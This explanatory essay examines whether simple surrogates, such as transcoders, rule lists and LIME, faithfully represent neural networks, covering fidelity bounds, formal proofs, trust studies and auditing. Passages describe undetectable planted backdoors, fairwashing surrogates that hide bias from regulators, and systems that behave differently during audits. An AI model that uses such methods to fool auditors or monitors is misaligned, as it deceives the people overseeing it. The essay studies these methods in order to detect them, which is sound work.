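*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for a similar task. It describes 270 networks trained to classify strings of parentheses. On unfamiliar strings, the networks fell into groups that followed different systematic rules. Patterns inside a network on familiar strings predicted which rule it would follow, sometimes even when the network did not need those patterns to carry out the rule. Disabling a component was a less reliable guide, because its effect on familiar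 strings was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones.

### Replacing the layers of a language model

Since 2025, researchers have built surrogates for much larger networks. A language model alternates attention layers with feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. A transcoder is a surrogate for a feedforward layer. It computes many signals called features, sets most of them to zero, and adds up the contributions of the rest. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder has new weights trained to imitate the layer, whereas the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues splits up a network's own weights.

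In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. Substituting the transcoder for all the feedforward layers gives a replacement model. This model is simple only in that few of its features are active at once. The largest version, built for a small 18-layer language model, had ten million features, but only about a hundred were active at any position in a text.

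The replacement model and the original chose the same most likely next token (a word or word fragment) on 50% of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports this as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text, but the test used only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text might be higher, because the selection removed the easiest tokens, or lower, because it also removed those the original got wrong.

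Part of the mismatch comes from errors that build up. The transcoder was fitted to signals inside the original model, but in the replacement it receives signals that its earlier errors have changed. Like the line fitted to x², it is then used outside the range on which it was fitted.

Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model matched 98.7% of the original's tokens on prompts about storing and using memories. The two studies used different models, transcoders and prompts, so the difference between 50% and 98.7% doesn't show that replacement models have improved.

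Researchers also measure how much of the variation in the feedforward layers' outputs a transcoder reproduces. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports 70–80% for two small open models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left an average of about 27% of the variation unexplained across the layers of a model with eight billion parameters. When each layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in some middle layers. When the distribution of active features across layers was learned in training instead, the share in those middle layers fell by less than two percentage points.

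### Handling what the replacement misses

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. If a feedforward layer outputs 5.0 at some point and the transcoder gives 4.2, they add an error term of 0.8. They also fix where the attention layers read from, using the original model's values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, points out that the corrected model is identical to the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

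Fidelity depends on how much of the output the error terms supply, not on this exact match. Even a transcoder that output only zeros would match perfectly after the correction, because the error terms would supply the whole output.

Researchers display the calculation as an attribution graph, with nodes for the words in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the output. The graph's replacement score is roughly the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. Suppose 80% of the influence on the output comes from one feature, 75% of that feature's input comes from the prompt, and error nodes supply the rest in both cases. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is higher because it averages the shares at each step instead of multiplying them, so here it would be between 0.75 and 0.8.

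One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph for the same prompt that used a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on its two smaller models.

Even these graphs are too large to read in full, so researchers remove the less important nodes. The simpler graph is easier to read but accounts for less of the calculation. In another example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

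The missing part is sometimes essential. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, it refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph therefore couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that removing certain error nodes from another study's circuits severely disrupted the model.

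Holding the attention layers fixed leaves another gap that the scores do not measure. When the model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it correctly answered (B), for 1945. The graph linked this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but not to anything that explained why 1945 was right. The model had found the correct option through attention, and the graph does not explain that step because attention was held fixed.

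### Two measures of fidelity that disagree

A transcoder can be judged by how well it reproduces the numbers inside a model or by how well the replacement model reproduces the original model's final predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler surrogate that keeps only the most active of a feedforward layer's own hidden units. They found that the two measures can rank these surrogates in opposite orders.

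Without further training, the simpler surrogate was worse on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction to its output. With this correction, the surrogate matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, but it still reproduced the layer's internal numbers much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce does not affect the model's behaviour.

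They also found that many transcoder features closely copied single hidden units in the original network. These features tended to reappear in transcoders trained from different random starts, while the others varied more. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that sparse autoencoders, a related kind of surrogate, can also learn different features from different random starts. If two equally good surrogates contain different features, a reader can't tell from the match alone which features reflect the network.

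A surrogate can match a network's behaviour while misrepresenting the steps that produce it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy network whose steps the researchers knew in advance. Suppose a network computes one intermediate result from its inputs, uses that to compute another, and then produces its output. Because early features in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute directly to later layers, the transcoder can represent this chain as several one-step calculations added together. The usual penalty on active features, which is meant to keep the account simple, can encourage this shortcut and so make the account less accurate. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

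Researchers can look for such differences by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their prompt-specific replacement models, which match the original perfectly until someone changes something. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). But the differences grew substantially over later layers, and the effects differed even more in size than in direction.

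## Working out which conclusions carry over to the network

Suppose a bank's surrogate is a short formula in which the credit score always rises with income. A regulator reads it and concludes that the network's score always rises with income too. This conclusion has three premises:

1. The surrogate has the property.
2. The surrogate matches the network to a stated degree on stated inputs.
3. Any model that matches the surrogate that closely on those inputs has the property too.

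The regulator can check the first premise by reading the formula and the second by measuring fidelity. People rarely state the third premise, and whether it is true depends on the property.

### Error rates

Suppose the surrogate makes the wrong decision about 8% of loan applicants and disagrees with the network about 5%. On the other 95%, the two models are either both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ only because of the disagreements:

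|network's error rate − surrogate's error rate| ≤ rate of disagreement

Out of 100 applicants, the surrogate misclassifies eight and disagrees with the network on five. If the surrogate is wrong on all five, the network is right on those and wrong on only the other three. If the surrogate is right on all five, the network is wrong on those as well as the eight, which makes 13. The network's error rate is therefore between 3% and 13%.

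A similar rule applies to numerical outputs if we measure error by root mean squared error. If, on this measure, a surrogate's predicted house prices are off by $50,000 and differ from the network's by $20,000, the network's predictions are off by between $30,000 and $70,000.

These bounds are rarely needed. To measure the surrogate's error rate, the bank needs applicants whose true outcomes it knows, and it can run the network on the same applicants to measure the network's error rate directly. The bounds mainly help people who can't run the network, such as a researcher who has access only to published figures for the surrogate's error and fidelity.

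### Differences between groups

The same reasoning applies to approval rates, but disagreements that are rare overall can be common within a small group. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for loans, and the surrogate approves 60% of each group. It disagrees with the network about only 50 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but all 50 are women whom the surrogate approves and the network refuses. The network therefore approves 70 women instead of 120, so its approval rate is 35% for women and 60% for men, even though the surrogate's rates are equal.

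Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a general rule for such cases in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the surrogate's error for each applicant is its output minus the network's. The difference between the two groups' average errors equals the difference between the surrogate's approval gap and the network's. In this example the average error is 0 for men and 50/200 = 0.25 for women, so the surrogate's gap is wrong by 25 percentage points.

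The direction of the disagreements matters as well as their number. If the network had approved 25 of the women the surrogate refused, and refused 25 of the women the surrogate approved, the two models would have approved women at the same rate. But a surrogate can have 90% fidelity for both groups and still get the gap between their approval rates wrong by 20 points, if it wrongly approves a tenth of the women and wrongly refuses a tenth of the men.

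Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much fidelity differed between groups in four real datasets. For each, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, then fitted several kinds of surrogate to both. Overall fidelity was always above 85%. But when they used LIME to explain the network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 points below the average.

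The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. These are the average differences between groups, in percentage points, when LIME explained the neural networks:

| Prediction and groups | Matching decisions | AUROC | Mean signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 12.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
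| Reoffending, by race | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

(AUROC measures how well the surrogate's scores separate the network's yes decisions from its no decisions, over all possible cut-offs.)

The rule about approval gaps uses only the last column. On the income data, LIME matched the network's individual decisions much less often for one sex than for the other, but its average predictions would have given nearly the right gap between the sexes. An auditor explaining decisions to individuals should look at the first column, and one comparing average outcomes should look at the last.

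Shorter explanations can make these differences worse. SHAP, a popular alternative to LIME, had no gaps when it used all the inputs, but had large ones when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to a few. LIME's gaps also tended to grow as it used fewer inputs. Training the surrogates to do better on poorly matched cases or small groups helped on some datasets but not others.

### Whether the output always rises

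The regulator's conclusion about income is about the shape of the network's function, and high fidelity gives much weaker support to conclusions of this kind. Suppose x is income in units of $100,000, running from 0 to 1, and the two models are

surrogate: y = x

network: y = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The surrogate's output never differs from the network's by more than 0.01, and if incomes are spread evenly, R² is about 0.9994. But the conclusion that the output always rises with income is true only of the surrogate. The network's slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which runs from −9 to 11, so its output falls over about 47% of the range. For example, if a customer's income rises from $49,794 to $50,108, their score drops from 0.508 to 0.491.

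The two models can have such different slopes because the ripples are very narrow, though tiny in height. Nobody would design a credit score like this, but a network with a single layer of about 320 hidden units could produce a similar zigzag. A fidelity score wouldn't reveal it.

A weaker conclusion does carry over. Because the two models' outputs are always within 0.01 of each other, a rise in x of more than 0.02 must raise the network's output. The bank can therefore promise that a raise of more than $2,000 will improve a customer's score, but not that any raise will. To promise even this, the bank must know the largest difference between the two models' outputs, which R² does not provide because it is an average.

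Other conclusions fail because a small mismatch between the surrogate and the network can change which of several options ranks first. Suppose a shopper finds the packet of rice with the lowest price per kilo and reports what that packet costs. If one kilo costs $2.00 and five kilos cost $10.05, the shopper reports $2.00. If the large packet becomes ten cents cheaper, the shopper reports $9.95. Similarly, when two reasons for refusing a loan are nearly tied, a small mismatch can lead a surrogate to give the wrong one as the main reason.

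In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this problem with integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. Its value is the total loss from cutting a system apart in the way that loses the least per severed connection. They fitted surrogate networks that predicted 262,144 of a system's responses to interventions almost perfectly, yet 1% of the surrogates gave values for integrated information that were wrong by more than 20%.

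### Rare cases and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the bank compares the surrogate with the network on 3,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no disagreement. If the models disagreed about a share p of all applicants, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the models disagree about at most 0.1% of applicants. In general, n random checks without a disagreement give a limit of about 3/n.

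If a million people apply, 0.1% is still 1,000 people. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million checks. The limit also holds only for applicants like those the bank sampled. If a recession brings in people with different incomes and debts, the 3,000 checks place no limit on how often the models disagree about them. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket networks, for example, matched the originals on familiar patterns but failed on new ones.

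A match on sampled inputs may not hold even for inputs very close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small networks that classify images. They searched for circuits by switching off components one by one while keeping the outputs within a set tolerance of the full network's. One version of the search checked the tolerance on sampled images. The other used a verification program to prove that it held for every image in a small neighbourhood around the samples.

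Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. All the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 units, compared with 13 for the sampled circuits. But finding a proved circuit took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for sampling.

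The program proves this by running the network and the circuit together on the same input and bounding the difference between their outputs. Analysing them separately would give a much weaker bound. In the building example, with the thermostat at 20 and outdoor temperatures from 9 to 11, the network's output and the line 44 − 2x₂ both range from 22 to 26. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by up to 4, although they are identical at every temperature.

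Random checks also fail to find a flaw that someone has hidden on purpose. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that whoever trains a network can plant an undetectable backdoor in it, which is a secret way to change an input slightly so that the network gives a different output. Without the secret, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could run the network and find an input on which it behaves differently from a clean one. A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs would therefore not reveal the backdoor. The result shows what a dishonest developer could do, but it is no reason to expect such backdoors in networks that nobody has tampered with.

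### Proving something about the network itself

A simple account of a network can support a firm conclusion about it if a proof bounds the effect of everything the account leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 transformers, trained from different random starts to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

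The networks all work in much the same way. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by 1, and the network copies whatever gets the most weight. If the input is 10, 40, 38, 5, then 40 gets about 12 times the weight of 38 and 92% of the total weight.

This account is approximate. The weights also depend slightly on the order of the numbers and on which number comes last, and the networks don't copy the smallest numbers reliably. The proofs allow for these deviations by assuming they have the worst possible effect on the output. If the answer would still be correct under that assumption, the network must be right on that input.

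A proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this type, never overestimates the network's accuracy. The second is the result of running that calculation on a particular network. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof consists of running the network on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst of the values being averaged. We can therefore show that the network is right on 10, 40, 38, 5 by checking simpler inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 10, 40, 10, 5 and 38, 40, 38, 5. The calculation then involves only three different numbers at a time. The shortest proofs involve two at a time and depend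 more on the account of how the network works.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy, at least | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
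| Two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

(The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are approximate.)

The averaging trick shows how knowing more about a network can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. In one situation the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11, and in another the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1, so the lead is always at least 9. But a proof that uses the lowest value of each part separately adds 0 and −1, and can't rule out a lead of −1. If we know that the second part depends mostly on the situation, we can move its average in each situation, 10 or 0, into the first part. The first part is then 10 in both situations, and what remains of the second is never below −1, so the proof gives the correct minimum of 9.

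### What the proofs add to testing

These proofs are much worse than a test for estimating accuracy. Testing a few thousand random inputs would show that the networks are right more than 99% of the time, while the shorter proofs guarantee only about 70%. But a proof's guarantee doesn't depend on the luck of a sample. A proof also covers separate groups of inputs, so Gross and colleagues can recalculate the guarantee for any other mix of valid inputs, which random checks can't do.

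The proofs also extend to cases too large to check completely. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The strategy that considers three numbers at a time took under two minutes to prove an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Measuring understanding by what remains unexplained

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof's description of the network's structure is correct. A proof that treats the network as a black box needs a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. The strategy of considering three numbers at a time splits the network into five tables,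 which leaves about 16,000 values.

Proofs were generally shorter when fewer dimensions were left unexplained. Proving a guarantee from an explanation tests it more strictly than measuring its length does, because a short explanation that gets the network wrong leaves large errors that the proof must allow for, which weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this when they simplified attention to a single pattern in which larger numbers get more weight. The better this pattern fitted a network, the higher the accuracy they could prove, even with proofs of the same length.

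Across all the strategies, though, those that used more understanding guaranteed lower accuracies, because they also left out more detail. Anyone judging a proof therefore needs to consider both its length and the accuracy it guarantees. For example, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes only one line and requires no understanding of the network.

Later work uses such proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives a new account of networks that learn operations like modular addition, and argues that this account is better than earlier ones because it leads to shorter proofs of higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes this as a general way to grade explanations of how a network works. The strength of the guarantee measures accuracy, and the length of the proof measures simplicity.

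### Using the surrogate instead of the network

Another way to get a guarantee is to verify the surrogate and then use it in place of the network. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this for networks trained to play a game or control a machine. It fits a decision tree to the network's actions, runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and refits the tree. The researchers proved that one such tree would never lose a simple version of the video game Pong.

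The proof is about the tree, so it holds even if the tree often disagrees with the network. The guarantee doesn't cover an operator who keeps using the network, because the network might lose where the tree would have moved differently. If the operator uses the tree instead, the guarantee applies in full and the three premises no longer matter, but the operator has to accept any loss in performance.

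### Larger networks

Proofs about whole networks become much harder as the number of layers grows. Each layer can amplify the errors in its input, and it adds errors of its own. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the errors from earlier layers, the total error after ten layers could reach 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The real errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to show why. Gross and colleagues had this problem even inside a single attention layer, when they simplified several of its matrices separately. They suspect that often no short, readable reason explains why such errors don't build up.

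*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a surrogate that describes many layers with one set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives useful limits within a single feedforward layer but none for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same hidden unit at once. A crosscoder trained to avoid this was easier to simplify. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each hidden unit, it retained 63% of its fidelity in one layer, while an ordinary one retained 10%.

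In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) work one layer at a time. They take a sentence, construct a region containing many slightly reworded versions of it, and prove a limit on how far a transcoder or sparse autoencoder can differ from the layer anywhere in that region. Most of their results are for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but they also verified surrogates for models with one to two billion parameters.

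The proved limits were larger in later layers of GPT-2. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger mismatches there, so weak proofs don't fully explain the increase. Retraining one sparse autoencoder to account for the whole region reduced its proved limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 after rewording for only two or three of the 20 most active features. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, so some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself.

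These guarantees extend to a whole model only if every possible output of one layer falls inside the region already verified for the next. The verified regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in one layer of GPT-2.

He and colleagues handled much larger models by accepting a small chance of error. They studied claims about which parts of a network carry a piece of information, such as "three attention heads carry the answer". Matching outputs can't settle such claims. Of 30 small networks that all did a task perfectly, ten needed two hidden units to carry the relevant information, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

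To test a claim, they copied the activity of the chosen parts from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. They also worked out the minimum number of trials needed on average:

trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted chance of certifying a false claim and D is the most evidence that an average trial can give against the closest alternative in which the claim is false. If α is 5% and D is 0.1, at least 30 trials are needed. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and the number of trials was within the range they had predicted in 89% of cases. These certificates apply to the kinds of prompts tested, so a certified set of heads might still fail to carry the answer on some unusual prompt.

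## Deciding whether the approximation justifies trust

A bank may have good evidence that its network works while its loan officers trust the network only because the software looks professional. Anyone judging such a case has to ask why people trust the network as well as whether it deserves their trust.

### What makes trust warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people always trust a model to do something in particular, such as to be accurate or to ignore race, and calls this a contract. On this account, a person trusts a model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. That trust is warranted if it results from the model's ability to keep the contract.

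This definition suggests measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring their trust again. Suppose 80% of the bank's loan officers trust its network, and engineers replace it with one that makes three times as many mistakes. If the share falls to 30% after a month, most of the trust depended on how well the network worked, but if it stays at 80%, the trust was unwarranted. Officers who judge the network only by a ten-term surrogate formula fitted to the old network have no reason to change their minds.

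*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Expensive software often has both a polished interface and a good model, so someone who judges by the interface will often trust a good model. The danger is that this trust will continue after an update ruins the model.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from following a model's true reasoning and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. People usually offer a surrogate as a source of intrinsic trust, but a reader who approves of the surrogate's reasoning may be approving of reasoning that the network doesn't use.

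### An explanation that leaves out race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether such an explanation could win people's trust. They recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. The students marked which of 37 recorded facts about defendants a model should and should not use. They objected most to the model using race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates.

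Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. It classified 83% of the defendants in a test set correctly. They also fitted three surrogates to it. All four models were short sets of if-then rules that people could read.

Each of 41 students saw either the classifier itself or one surrogate, along with how closely it matched the classifier. The students then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

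| What students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The second and third surrogates differ by 0.7 percentage points in fidelity and by 78 points in trust. Most of the students' written reasons concerned whether race and gender appeared. A warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not prevent the effect.

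The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% is one student out of eleven, but chance is very unlikely to produce a difference as large as 9.1% versus 88%. A more serious limitation is that the students risked nothing by saying yes, so the study did not measure trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it. A judge who had to answer for the model's decisions might ask more questions.

The surrogates were also misleading for only one purpose. A student could have used the third surrogate to predict quite accurately which defendants the classifier would label risky, but not to find out whether the classifier used race.

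### How a surrogate can hide an input

A surrogate can leave out race and still match the classifier if other inputs carry the same information. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's simplest example, a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every case that occurs. The model outputs yes when x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate outputs yes when x₁ is at least 0. The surrogate has perfect fidelity even though it does not use x₂.

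Real inputs are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out how well an approximate substitute can do. Their limit is

disagreement ≤ d + 2r + s

Here d is how often the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the classifier, and r is how often the best model of any size that avoids the forbidden inputs disagrees with the classifier. The third quantity, s, is how much more a surrogate disagrees with that model when the surrogate must avoid those inputs too. If d is 1%, r is 2% and s is 1%, there is a readable surrogate that does not use race and disagrees with the classifier at most 6% of the time.

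A made-up input can reveal the substitution. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the surrogate outputs yes and the model outputs no. An auditor who can run the bail classifier could likewise change only a defendant's race and see whether the output changes. This shows whether the classifier uses race directly, but not whether it uses a proxy such as postcode.

Another remedy let six of the 47 students ask for different explanations of the classifier, including one organised by race or gender. Only one of the six then trusted the classifier. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, and the remedy depends on people knowing what to ask.

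### Choosing the surrogate that looks fairest

A company with something to hide can automate the search for a flattering surrogate. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name, which means promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. Their program, LaundryML, looks for a list of if-then rules that minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

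Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The user chooses β, the weight on fairness, and λ, the weight on brevity.

Suppose one rule list disagrees with the network on 6% of cases and has an unfairness of 0.12, while another of the same length disagrees on 9% and has an unfairness of 0.05. With β at 0, the first list has the better score, 0.06 against 0.09 (lower is better). Raising β to 0.5 makes the second list better, 0.07 against 0.09, and the company can show that list to a regulator.

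Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted from census data whether people had high incomes. Its rates for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, LaundryML cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but agreement was only 74.8%, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

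Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhoods of similar people showed unequal treatment. For every woman, the program found rules that gave the same decision as the model but had no gap between men and women in her neighbourhood.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on four datasets, surrogates with less than half the unfairness of the original model kept fidelities above 81%, 90%, 92% and 96%. The surrogates matched the model about as well on people whose data wasn't used to fit them, and they also matched other models trained for the same task. Auditors therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity to detect fairwashing.

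A company can mislead people even with a true explanation. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed a decision, and there are usually several such changes. Suppose a refused applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more income or with a different postcode. If the bank reports only the income, the applicant has no reason to suspect that the postcode mattered. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies this kind of selection.

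### How auditors can respond

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed checking how a surrogate errs within each group. Suppose it approves a share T of the people the network approves and a share F of those the network refuses. If T and F are the same for men and women,

surrogate's approval gap = (T − F) × network's approval gap

Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 35% of women, and its surrogate approves 95% of the applicants the network approves and 5% of those it rejects. The surrogate then approves 59% of men and 36.5% of women, a gap of 22.5 points instead of 25. Even a surrogate that wasn't built to mislead therefore makes an unfair network look slightly fairer, which is why Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing while the network is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect.

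A company can hide most of the gap only if T or F differs between the groups, for instance because the surrogate approves many women whom the network refuses. The researchers' detector, FRAUD-Detect, looks for such differences. When they simulated a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it, the surrogate still had a gap of more than 10 points.

But a difference between groups doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Balagopalan and colleagues found large differences in surrogates that nobody had tried to manipulate. The detector also relies on the network's recorded decisions being genuine, and a company might give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers.

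*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second kind of deception. It mentions criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly behaved differently during the audit than before it. The paper proves that if a company knows everything the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. It therefore recommends that auditors collect cases with known correct answers and keep them secret.

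Suppose an auditor has secret data on 500 men and 500 women whose loan outcomes are known, and networks that haven't been manipulated get about 80 of the 1,000 wrong. The auditor treats 100 or more errors as suspicious. To hide an approval gap of 25 points, the bank must change at least 125 of its network's answers. If 100 of those were right and 25 were wrong, errors rise from 80 to 155, and the auditor notices. Hiding a gap of 3 points takes only 15 changes, which can raise errors to 95 at most, below the auditor's threshold. Secret data therefore limits how much unfairness a company can hide, but the company can still hide some.

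Companies can also choose which records the auditor sees. Leaving out some of the women they refused makes the measured gap in approval rates smaller. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines statistical tests that compare the sample with the population it should represent, and describes an arms race between faking compliance and detecting it.

For companies that want to keep their models secret, *ExpProof* (2025) proposes backing explanations with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank could use such a proof to show that it followed an agreed procedure on the model it says it uses. But if that procedure produces surrogates that leave out race, the proof will certify a misleading explanation.

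### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants people to abandon this approach and design interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, she argues, the bank could use the explanation instead of the black box. Otherwise the explanation is wrong for some inputs, and in her view nobody should base a decision about someone's loan or liberty on it.

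The first half is convincing for anyone who only wants the outputs, though researchers who want to know how a network adds numbers still have to study the network. A bank with a ten-term formula that always gives the same score as its network has no reason to keep running the network. But the match must hold for every possible input, and the example with x₁ and x₂ shows that a perfect match on real cases isn't enough.

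The second half needs another premise, because a surrogate can make errors that don't affect the point at issue. The surrogate that missed a network's tiny ripples still supported the conclusion that a raise of more than $2,000 improves a customer's score. A bank can also find many of the errors itself by running both models on each new applicant. If the surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of applicants, the bank can withhold the explanation from the one in ten for whom the models disagree.

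The bank can't use this method to find cases where the two models agree for different reasons. If the bail classifier and the third surrogate both label a defendant risky, the defendant may get an explanation based on missed court dates even though the classifier used race. This problem supports Rudin's conclusion better than imperfect fidelity does, because it can occur even when the outputs match.

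The bail experiment also supports her. The classifier was itself a short set of rules, and ten of the eleven students who read it refused to deploy it. Reading the real model gave them a good reason to distrust it, which was not visible in two of the three surrogates.

### When a false explanation is good enough

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a surrogate can provide understanding of a network without perfect fidelity or a similar algorithm. He is responding to what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that a surrogate can't explain a network because it uses a different algorithm and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent things, and scientists still learn from them.

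The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the law's error is only about half a percent. At a little under 60 times that pressure, the gas turns into a liquid, which the law doesn't predict.

Fleisher's reply refutes the claim that any falsehood disqualifies an explanation, but it doesn't show that surrogates are as useful as the gas law. Engineers know when the gas law fails because many people have tested it against real gases. The reader of a surrogate often has only one fidelity score, from the company that fitted it.

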